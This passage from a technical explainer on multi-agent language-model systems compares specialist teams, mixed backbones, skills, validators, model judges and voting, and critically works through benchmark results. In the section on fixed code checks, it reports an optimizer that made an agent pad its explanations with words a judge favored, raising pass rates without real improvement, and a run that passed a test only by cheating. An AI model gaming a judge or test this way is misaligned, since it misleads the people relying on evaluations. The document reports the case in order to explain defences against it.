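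The planning specialist passes the problem to a constraint solver, an ordinary program that returns either a valid plan or the requirements that conflict. The system correctly handled all four solvable planning requests and 9 of 10 questions about the factory's capabilities. It proposed a concrete repair for three of the four unsolvable requests. Most of the reliability in planning must come from the solver, and a general agent using the same solver would get that benefit too. The argument for a separate planning agent is that it is more focused and its errors are easier to trace, but these scores are for the whole system and don't test either claim.

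### EvoMAS: roles that emerge from a search

In the systems described so far, a person or a model decided on the specialists before the run. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to revise them for each task. A team's configuration file specifies each agent's prompt, backbone model and tools, and which agent receives whose output. A designer model, Claude 4 Sonnet by default, picks promising teams from a pool and adapts them to the task. It runs them, reads the record of the run, and either changes one kind of component or combines two teams. A judge model scores the results. The best team answers the task and joins the pool for later tasks.

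The pool starts with teams that people designed, and many of their agents are copies of each other. One has six identical workers and an aggregator. Hu and colleagues describe what happened when this team worked on arithmetic with invented operators, where the answer was A + B − C and the three parts together required about 60 nested operations. Every worker programmed the operators correctly, but ran out of output tokens partway through the calculation. The search arrived at a different team:

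1. A decomposer reads the problem and separates A, B and C, without solving anything.
2. Three sub-solvers each compute one of them.
3. A combiner calculates A + B − C.

In another case, five of the six workers made the same mistake with brackets in a logic problem. The aggregator still got the right answer because it ran the candidate expressions itself. The designer replaced the six workers with two solvers and a dedicated verifier. Teams typically shrank from 7–19 agents to 3–5 as they evolved, while the number of distinct roles rose slightly.

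The arithmetic team combined specialization with a higher token limit, so their effects are hard to separate. Each sub-solver did a third of the calculation with a limit of 8,192 output tokens, twice that of the original workers. A single worker with the sub-solvers' combined limit of 24,576 tokens might also have finished.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on BBEH (23 kinds of difficult reasoning problem), WorkBench (office tasks that require tools) and two sets of real software issues from SWE-bench. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-235B or Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each cell gives the best result from any of the three models, except in the last column, where the designer could mix models.

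| Benchmark | Single agent | Team designed by people | EvoMAS, one backbone | EvoMAS, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 37.8% | 46.2% | 52.8% | 58.7% |
| WorkBench | 40.1% | 39.3% | 44.5% | 48.9% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 40.8% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.4% | 44.3% | 60.4% | 63.8% |

EvoMAS uses roughly 10 to 13 times as many tokens per task as a single agent, so Hu and colleagues also ran comparisons at matched budgets. On SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single agent resolved 33.6% of issues with 2.3 million tokens per task, and letting it retry up to 29 million tokens didn't raise that rate. Ten attempts with a judge picking the best reached 37.8% at 40 million tokens. EvoMAS reached 42.7% at 29 million, so extra tokens alone don't account for its lead.

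Specialization isn't the only remaining explanation, however, because the search changes prompts, backbones, tools and structure together. In this comparison, a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, also wrote the team's prompts after seeing the task. The result depends heavily on which model designs the team. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed the mixed teams instead, they resolved 56.4% of issues, the same share as a single agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Hu and colleagues compare this result with a "best baseline" of 50.2%, overlooking the single agent's 56.4% in their own main results.

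The most informative test uses one model as both designer and backbone. Hu and colleagues ran this test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and report 79.1%, against 71.4% for a single agent with the same budget. But their appendix gives 72.2% for what appears to be the same setup, so the advantage is either 7.7 points or 0.8, depending on which figure is right.

Much of the gain also comes from experience with earlier tasks. On a smaller version of BBEH with Qwen3-235B, a single agent scored 36.6%. EvoMAS scored 40.4% when it started afresh on every task and 49.1% when it could keep successful teams and notes. Starting from an empty pool, it scored only 33.5%, below the single agent. The search needs reasonable teams to start from, but people don't have to design them. EvoMAS scored 47.4% when it started with five teams that an agent had generated.

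### Mixed backbones

In the EvoMAS results, teams with mixed backbones beat the best single-backbone teams on three of the four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, the mixed team scored 4.7 points lower than the team that used Qwen3-Coder-480B throughout. These differences can't be attributed to mixing alone, because the search evolved separate teams in each condition and so didn't hold their structure fixed.

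Most of the gain on BBEH may have a simpler explanation, which is that the two models are good at different types of problem. Teams on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.5% at tracking shuffled objects, while teams on Qwen3-235B scored 7.7%. On a set of board-game logic questions, the Qwen3-235B teams scored 86.8% and the Claude teams 39.5%. Taking the better score for each of the 23 problem types gives an average of about 59%, about the same as the mixed teams. A router that sent each type of problem to a team running on one suitable model could therefore do about as well, without mixing models inside a team. The 59% estimate is slightly optimistic because the better model was chosen after seeing the scores, but many of the gaps are too wide to be noise.

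Guan and colleagues come closer to a test with a fixed structure. They kept their routing method and tested teams of three or five agents on medical exam questions. The agents in a team were either identical or differed in skills, backbone models, or both. With three agents, variety helped only slightly, and teams with different backbones did a little better than teams with different skills. With five, teams with different skills did best. The results appear only in a chart, and the other tests on this benchmark use 100 questions, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

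A system with varied agents also needs a good rule for choosing among them. In a separate test on 100 medical questions, Guan and colleagues' single agent scored 51%. Choosing an agent at random scored 52%, and taking turns scored 48%. Using the agent with the highest matching score reached 74%. The matching score includes past success, so some of the improvement may come from finding the strongest agent overall, which a router could do without considering the question.

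### What a specialist gives up

The most basic drawback is missing context. In the Oslo example, a specialist that received the cities and flights but not the conference could plan the trip in reverse, and it couldn't detect the mistake from its own context. Claude Code's subagents start without the history of the main conversation and can't talk to each other, so Anthropic recommends keeping dependent steps, small tasks and edits to the same file in one session.

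Giving every specialist the full context avoids this problem but increases the number of tokens the system has to read. If seven agents each receive a 2,000-token request, the system processes 14,000 tokens before counting any handoffs. Handoffs can grow faster than this as agents are added. EvoMAS, for example, passes each agent the outputs of all agents that ran before it. In a chain of *k* agents that each write *m* tokens, the agents read a total of *m* × *k* × (*k* − 1) ÷ 2 tokens of earlier output, which is 10,000 tokens for five agents that write 1,000 each.

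Specialists can also repeat each other's work. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Writing these instructions takes tokens and requires the lead agent to understand the problem well enough to divide it.

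An agent with a fixed role may lack a tool its work requires. A third of WorkBench's tasks involve several kinds of office software, so an agent with only calendar functions can't finish them alone. Hu and colleagues also tested MetaGPT and ChatDev, another simulated software company, on SWE-bench. They gave the worker roles the full tools for exploring and editing a code repository. Roles such as architect and quality engineer only reasoned about other agents' output, so the architect had to plan changes to code it couldn't open.

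On SWE-bench Verified, MetaGPT's roles raised the score of the weakest of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33.6% to 40.9%, but lowered Qwen3-235B from 50.2% to 44.3% and Qwen3-Coder-480B from 56.4% to 43.8%. ChatDev scored lower than a single agent with all three models. In the records of these runs, only the engineer read files and wrote patches, and the planning roles sometimes contradicted each other. EvoMAS replaced the five stages with one planner, two or three workers that each attempt the whole fix, and a judge.

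Adding specialists also makes the router's job harder. Anthropic warns that a large roster makes automatic delegation in Claude Code less reliable, and says most teams settle on a handful. A subagent description such as "Reviews code for security issues before commits" works better than "security expert", because the main agent can tell from it when to delegate.

### Skills: specialist knowledge without another agent

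A skill is a set of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In Claude Code, it is a folder with a main instruction file and, optionally, templates, example outputs and scripts. The user can invoke it by name, or the agent can load it when the task matches its description. Standing project instructions, by contrast, are included in every conversation's context.

Loading instructions on demand avoids some of the problems of one large prompt. Suppose a developer has ten sets of instructions, each 1,500 tokens long with a 50-token description. Putting every set in the prompt takes 15,000 tokens. With skills, the agent reads 500 tokens of descriptions and the 1,500 tokens of instructions it needs. The instructions for trips and calendars can then interfere with each other only when a task requires both, and the agent that applies them already has the information about the Oslo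 conference in its context.

A skill can hold much of what made Lin and colleagues' travel agents effective, such as methods from the field, rules and worked procedures. It doesn't provide a second context window, parallel work or a reviewer that hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning. Once loaded, it also takes up space in the main context. A poor description can lead the agent to load the wrong skill or none, just as a router can choose the wrong specialist. Skills can also be combined with separate agents, as in Anthropic's example of a code-review skill that starts three subagents. Anthropic's guide includes no measurements comparing skills with separate specialists. A fair test would give one agent the specialists' prompt text as skills, along with the same tools and token budget.

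## Validators: when checking and repair raise accuracy

A validator can provide the independent review that skills can't, but it raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. The auditor in the Oslo example corrected the trip's dates, but it would have made a correct plan wrong if it had used the wrong rule for flight days.

### Verdicts, objections and rewrites

The simplest validator returns only a verdict. In *BMW Agents* (2024), a verifier reads a workflow's final result and returns true or false. A verdict can also determine the next step. In a search team in *Dr. MAS* (2026), the verifier checks whether the evidence gathered so far is sufficient, and the team keeps searching if it isn't.

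Many validators give reasons when they reject a draft, so that the drafting agent knows what to fix. In Ge and Guo's SERO, the validator reads the aggregator's draft. If it flags a problem, the program calls the aggregator again with the draft and the objections. The validator's short-term credit rises when a repair adopts its feedback, so a mistaken objection can also raise its credit if the aggregator accepts it. A validator that rewrites the answer itself, like the auditor in the Oslo example, avoids the extra call, but its rewrite goes unchecked.

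SERO checks after aggregation. For mathematics, *SRPO* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead has a verifier check candidate solutions before an aggregator gives the answer. This can keep bad candidates away from the aggregator, but it misses any error the aggregator makes. A check at the end covers the text that the parser receives, but it requires another aggregator call whenever the validator rejects that text.

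A reviewer can also check the plan before any agent starts work, as in one design in *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Checking each subtask can stop an error before other agents build on it, but every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of five correct subtasks has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, 41% of error-free runs will have at least one false alarm.

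The response to an error flagged by a validator should depend on the fault. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends repairing a local defect locally and rechecking it. If a prerequisite has changed, the system should revise the plan and recheck every result the change affects. Before repeating an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, an agent should check whether the earlier attempt succeeded.

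A validator can be a language model, ordinary code or an exact solver. A language model can apply any criterion that can be stated in words, but it sometimes accepts wrong outputs and rejects correct ones. Ordinary code gives the same result every time, but it checks only the properties its author thought to test. An exact solver, like the one in Vieira da Silva and colleagues' factory assistant, can also establish that no valid plan exists.

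### The condition for a net gain

Five shares determine the result of one round of checking and repair:

- *a*: the share of drafts that are correct
- *d*: the share of wrong drafts that the validator flags
- *r*: the share of those flagged wrong drafts that the repair corrects
- *f*: the share of correct drafts that the validator flags
- *b*: the share of those flagged correct drafts that the repair spoils

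A correct draft stays correct unless the validator flags it and the repair spoils it. A wrong draft becomes correct only if the validator flags it and the repair works. Therefore:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

Two invented validators show how far the result can move:

| Validator | *a* | *d* | *r* | *f* | *b* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.722 |
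| Erratic | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.552 |

The careful validator gains 14 points of accuracy by repairing wrong drafts and loses 1.8 by spoiling correct ones, for a net gain of 12.2. The erratic validator gains 2.4 points and loses 7.2, for a net loss of 4.8. It flags 30% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones, so its flags don't help identify which drafts are wrong.

Checking raises accuracy when (1 − *a*)*dr* is greater than *afb*. As drafts get better, the validator has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. The careful validator has no net effect on accuracy when about 92% of drafts are correct, and when 95% are correct it lowers accuracy to 93.9%. A validator that helped an older backbone can therefore make a newer, more accurate one worse, unless the validator's error rates also improve.

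If a validator can only accept or reject, the system can keep drawing new drafts until one passes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the value of this with "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's original accuracy. In the notation above:

verifier gain = *a*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)] − *a*

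With unlimited attempts, the careful validator would raise accuracy by 21.8 points and the erratic one would not raise it at all. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of solver and verifier and found that the actual gains matched the formula more closely with ten attempts than with three.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system whose critics can veto plans, code and outputs. The paper reports that, in an evaluation on 522 production sessions, the system intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. The interception rate is an estimate of *d* in the formula, but the change in accuracy also depends on how many repairs worked and how many correct drafts the critics sent back.

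### VeriMAP: a check for every subtask

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, have the planner write the checks. Since the planner has the whole task in its context, it can specify what each part must deliver for the rest to work. Their system, VeriMAP, works in four steps:

1. The planner splits the task into subtasks and maps which ones depend on which. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and writes checks, either in Python or in plain language.
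2. The executor receives one subtask and the earlier outputs it needs, but never the whole task. It can use tools, and it returns a structured result under the agreed names.
3. The verifier runs every check. An interpreter runs the Python checks, and a language model applies the others. One failed check fails the subtask, and the verifier returns an error trace or an explanation.
4. The coordinator gives the executor this feedback and lets it try again, up to a default limit of three attempts. If they all fail, the planner writes a new plan from the record of the run, and execution restarts from the top. The default limit on these rounds is five.

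In one competition problem, the task is to decide whether there is a number *x* that does not solve (1 + *k*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*k* + 2)*x*² − 4*k* = 0 for any value of *k*. The executor proposed 2 and −2, and in a comparison system a generic model verifier accepted both. VeriMAP's planner had written code that substitutes each candidate into the equation. The check failed because −2 solves the equation for every *k*, and the executor then answered 2, which is correct.

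Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor, both now old models. Their five datasets cover questions that require several retrieved articles (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). The single agents had the same tools. One baseline team planned without checks, and another added a generic verifier, a model that judges each output against the subtask's instruction.

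| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-4o-mini | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Team without checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Team with generic verifier | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP, one plan only | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |
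| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP scores highest on every dataset, but its lead over a single GPT-4.1 agent ranges from 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG to 0.4 on Olympiads. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which has 148 problems, its 4.1-point lead amounts to six problems.

Much of the gain from checking recovers accuracy lost by dividing the work. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini scores 90.0% alone but only 57.2% when it executes GPT-4.1's plans without checks. VeriMAP scores 36 points higher than that unchecked team, but less than two points higher than GPT-4.1 alone. Without replanning, VeriMAP scores lower than the single GPT-4.1 agent on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads.

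The generic verifier did not raise accuracy on BigCodeBench-Hard. It apparently accepted every wrong answer, making *d* zero in the formula, since its reported false-acceptance rate of 71.6% equals the share of tasks its team got wrong. VeriMAP's checks accepted wrong answers on 23.0% of tasks, but they also flagged correct answers on 21.6% of tasks, more than half of those it got right. On Olympiads, VeriMAP's checks accepted nearly all of the wrong answers that remained at the end. Other wrong drafts had already been sent back for another attempt, so this overstates how often the checks accept a wrong first draft.

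VeriMAP's results vary with the planner. With o3 as planner, it beat a single o3 agent by 9.8 points on Olympiads but trailed it by 6.4 points on HumanEval. With Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, compared with 84.4% for the single agent and 74.2% for the team without checks. False alarms may be part of the reason. In the GPT-4.1 runs, MultiHopRAG tasks averaged more than seven plain-language checks each, and one failed check rejects a subtask.

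VeriMAP generally costs more per task than a single agent, and Xu and colleagues put the difference on the order of a tenth of a cent. They don't report results for a single agent with the same budget for retries. The team with the generic verifier also retries and replans, so VeriMAP's lead over that team is better evidence that the planner's checks themselves help than its lead over a single agent.

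### VMAO: judging whether an answer is complete

Code can't easily test the answer to a question such as why customer satisfaction fell. *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to verify answers to market research questions of this kind. In its system, VMAO, a planner splits the question into sub-questions with criteria for completeness, and specialist agents answer them, in parallel where possible. The verifier scores each answer's completeness from 0 to 1, lists gaps and contradictions, and recommends accepting the answer, retrying or escalating. A replanner then repeats weak sub-questions or adds new ones, keeping the earlier findings.

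In the paper's example, two of five sub-questions are complete after one round. The replanner retries the other three and adds two new ones, after which six of the seven are complete. The system stops when 80% are complete, or when half are complete and confidence is at least 75%. It also stops if a round brings less than 5% improvement, after three rounds, or when it reaches a million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 questions, with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

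| System | Completeness (1–5) | Source quality (1–5) | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 s |
| Fixed pipeline without verification | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 s |
| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 s |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the verifier during the runs and also scored the final answers. The same model therefore decided what was missing and later graded completeness, which probably favors VMAO, although human experts reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them. The comparison also has no version of VMAO without the verifier, and the single agent used less than an eighth as many tokens as VMAO.

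The system stopped work on over three-quarters of the questions because of diminishing returns or a limit on rounds or tokens. Most replans were retries, which Zhang and colleagues attribute more to failed tools and thin search results than to poor initial plans. A simpler check for empty or failed searches might catch some of the same problems. The scores also don't measure correctness, because the questions have no single right answer. An answer can cover every aspect with good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion.

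### Why a model misses its own errors

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

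A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when the same errors appear in its own replies instead of the user's messages. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. These models could therefore correct many of the errors that they missed in their own replies.

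The blind spot seems to come from training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median counts per example are 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

These results exaggerate the benefit of giving the draft to a fresh agent, because the errors were planted. A fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and when Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

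*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh contexts by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two.

| What the reviewer received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
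| The text alone, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The text and original prompt, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single self-review. Song's first version had also reported a significant advantage over the single self-review, but it was no longer significant after Song averaged across runs and excluded one self-review run whose records Song couldn't verify. The reviewers missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition, so reviewing in a fresh session doesn't replace a good test.

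A validator for planning also needs the original request. Without it, a route that ignores the Oslo conference looks correct. The verifier in *BMW Agents* checks the result against the user's instruction. To avoid bias, it doesn't receive the plan or the partial results that led to the result.

The evidence for giving the validator a different backbone is stronger. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used self-checking phrases in 96% of their outputs, compared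 with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Part of the advantage of checking across model families may come from the problems being easier to check. A strong model tends to make mistakes on problems it finds hard, while a weaker model from another family also fails on problems the strong model can solve. The weaker model's lower accuracy also leaves more room for improvement. The study is a good reason to try a different backbone, but its averages don't predict the gain for any particular pair.

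Gains also varied by task and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is much quicker to check than to produce, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

### Fixed code checks and model judges

Wahi argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) that a model's approval should never override a failed code check. The evidence comes from systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep the versions that score best. A biased judge is especially harmful in these systems because they find and keep whatever it overrates. In one case, the optimizer made an agent fill its explanations with words the judge favored. Their pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects.

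Wahi compared a judge's ratings of 54 code directories with reference scores. After four successive changes to the rubric, exact agreement had fallen from 46.3% (25 directories) to 42.6% (23). Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9% (28). These results come from single runs, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores, so they are weak evidence for any general rule about judges.

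In Wahi's design, a proposed change to a prompt must pass four code checks. Two limit the number of new examples and edits. Another looks for instructions to read files or run commands, and the last tests that the prompt still parses and keeps its output contract. A model then reviews the change for qualities that code can't assess, such as whether a new rule generalizes. The system applies the change only if it passes both the code checks and the model's review, and reverses it if the pass rate drops.

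Over about 50 iterations, the fixed gates logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were for drops in the pass rate, three for forbidden tool instructions, two for excess examples, one for a prompt that had lost its rubric, and one for a run that passed a test case no agent could pass without cheating. The pass-rate gate is only partly independent of model judgment, because in some test suites a model decides whether each case passes.

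Validators written as code can also be wrong. In an early prototype, a parser silently replaced unreadable ratings with a default of 3. A prompt with its entire rubric deleted then beat the original, with an average error of 0.92 against 0.96. Another program marked correct quotations as wrong because they omitted boilerplate and so shared too few words with the reference. Some questions have no fixed test, and model judges can get them wrong too. One judge treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal 36-month contract term, and Wahi lists this kind of misjudgment as unsolved.

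### What code can settle on a calendar

Calendar planning has requirements of both kinds. In an invented example that follows the pattern of NaturalPlan's calendar problems, Ana and Ben need a half-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Ana is busy from 9:00 to 11:00 and from 14:00 to 16:30, and Ben is busy from 11:00 to 13:30. Ben would rather not meet after 15:00.

| Requirement | How to check it |
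|---|---|
| The meeting lasts half an hour | Code subtracts the start time from the end time |
| It falls within working hours | Code compares it with 9:00 and 17:00 |
| Nobody is busy | Code tests the slot against every busy period |
| The answer has the required form | Code matches it against a text pattern |
| Ben's preference is respected | Code compares times, after someone decides that the preference is binding |
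| The extracted times match the request | Someone must read the request correctly |

A meeting overlaps a busy period if it starts before the busy period ends and ends after the busy period starts. A meeting from 13:45 to 14:15 conflicts with Ana's busy period, which starts at 14:00. One from 13:30 to 14:00 fits, since it starts when Ben becomes free and ends when Ana becomes busy. A validator that treated touching periods as overlapping would reject this correct answer. Ge and Guo spell out the boundary rule in their prompts.

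The slot from 16:30 to 17:00 passes every test except Ben's preference. Ge and Guo tell their agents to treat preferences in these problems as hard constraints, so only the earlier slot remains. In an office, "would rather not" might be negotiable, and code can't determine whether it is from the times alone.

If the data is correct, code can search for a valid answer as well as check one. If meetings start on the hour or half hour, Monday has only 16 possible slots, and a program can test them all. The model then only has to turn the request into data, a step that more elaborate validators also depend on. *PlanGEN*, for example, combines a constraint agent, a verification agent and a selection agent that chooses a search method to suit the problem's difficulty. It reports that the three agents together improve on the strongest baseline by about 8% on NaturalPlan.

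If the router records that Ben is free from 13:00 instead of 13:30, a meeting from 13:00 to 13:30 passes every code check but conflicts with Ben's calendar. A validator that relies on the router's sheet will miss the mistake. A second agent can extract the times separately from the original request, and code can compare the two lists. This catches the error unless both agents misread the request in the same way, which is more likely if they use the same underlying model.

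## Aggregators: voting, selecting and rewriting

Suppose three agents extract Ben's free time from the same request. Two return 13:30 and the third returns 13:00. A program can count votes and take 13:30, a judge can compare the answers with the request and pick one, or another agent can read all three and write its own answer. Some systems combine these methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it can return |
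|---|---|---|
| Voting | answers that a program can match, from agents that are usually right and make different mistakes | the most common answer |
| Selecting | at least one good candidate, and a judge that can recognize it | any one candidate, unchanged |
| Rewriting | a model that can tell good parts from bad and fit them together | a new answer, which may be better or worse than every candidate |

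Voting takes almost no extra compute once the candidates exist. A judge model has to process the candidates, and comparing every pair of *k* candidates takes *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, or 3 for three candidates and 45 for ten. Rewriting can take a single call, but that call has every candidate in its context.

### Answers that a program can count

A calendar slot suits voting because a program can convert "1:30 pm" and "13:30" to the same value and count them together. But a program can also misread answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, initially graded answers with a program that took the first letter it found, which put the measured accuracy of Llama-4-Maverick, which gives wordy answers, off by 26 points. A vote using the same program would have miscounted that model's answers.

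Whole itineraries are harder to count. Without the conference, the trip to Oslo, Vienna and Rome has two valid plans:

- **Plan A:** Oslo on days 1–2, Vienna on days 2–3, Rome on days 3–5
- **Plan B:** Rome on days 1–3, Vienna on days 3–4, Oslo on days 4–5

If one agent writes plan A, another writes plan B and a third makes a mistake, each plan gets one vote and the result is a tie. Voting on each part separately doesn't help, because the parts depend on each other. For example, an itinerary that follows plan A as far as Vienna and plan B from there spends days 1–2 in Oslo, days 2–4 in Vienna and days 4–5 in Oslo again. Both flights exist and the trip lasts five days, but it leaves out Rome.

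With the conference, only plan A is valid, so a program could extract the flight days and vote on the complete list. But the vote would still discard the correct parts of flawed plans. One agent may have the cities in the right order but count the days wrongly, while another counts correctly but includes a flight that doesn't exist. Neither plan should win the vote, but a rewriting aggregator could take the order from the first and the counting rule from the second.

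Hu and colleagues compared a majority-vote team with a single agent on maths and software problems. Using Claude 4 Sonnet, the team solved 29 of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, whose answers are whole numbers, and the single agent solved 26. Three extra problems are weak evidence that voting helps. On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team resolved 30.3% and the single agent 33.6%, although the team used five times as many tokens. The software result is to be expected, because correct patches can differ in every line and so may not match in a vote.

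### The arithmetic of a majority

Take three independent solvers, each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

All three solvers are wrong only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so at least one is right 97.3% of the time, which is the highest accuracy a perfect judge could reach. If the solvers always make the same errors, both figures fall to 70%. Real teams lie between these extremes. The middle row assumes that the three solvers give identical answers on half of the questions and independent answers on the rest.

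| Errors | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| Identical on half the questions | 74.2% | 83.7% |
| Fully coinciding | 70% | 70% |

Shared errors reduce the accuracy of the perfect judge far more than that of the vote, because the judge's advantage comes from cases where one solver is right and the others are wrong.

Voting also requires solvers that are right more often than not. If three independent solvers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. Even when every solver is right more than half the time, the vote can be less accurate than the best one. Independent solvers with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% reach 78.8% by majority, so the developer would do better to use the first one alone.

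Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, put the quality of a judge on a scale *s*, where 0 means picking at random and 1 means always picking the best candidate:

result = average candidate + *s* × (best candidate − average candidate)

For the team of solvers with 80%, 70% and 60% accuracy, a random pick is right 70% of the time and a perfect pick 97.6%. The judge matches the strongest solver when *s* = (80 − 70) ÷ (97.6 − 70), or about 0.36. If *s* is lower, the mixed team is less accurate than its best member alone.

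### How far errors coincide

Real solvers are far from independent. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each maths problem from their trained team on Qwen3-4B. Averaged over six benchmarks, a response was right 61.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right on 77.9% of problems. If each response had an independent 61.3% chance of being right, at least one would be right on virtually every problem. Instead, the team kept failing on the same hard problems. A perfect judge, which picks a right response whenever there is one, could still have raised accuracy by 16.6 points.

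Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that figure overstates what a judge could gain, because 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time on a question with four options. When Chen removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models tested were wrong on the same 12.7% of questions.

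*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, with no publicly stated link between the two models. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. A team of the strongest available models may therefore make similar errors even if the models come from different vendors.

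The share of questions on which two models are both wrong depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They used small classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation was lower for pairs of models from different families (0.26) than for pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 8.4%).

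The formula shows why the effect is small. For two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each error rate to 25% reduces them to 13.0%. A somewhat more accurate model can therefore help more than one from a different family. Adding many models also has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a measurement by Kohli (2026) in which nine frontier models together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

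Correlations between pairs still don't determine how a larger team will do. In both of these invented cases, three solvers are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated:

| Who is wrong (four equally likely cases) | Majority right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|
| only A; only B; only C; all three | 75% | 75% |
| nobody; A and B; A and C; B and C | 25% | 100% |

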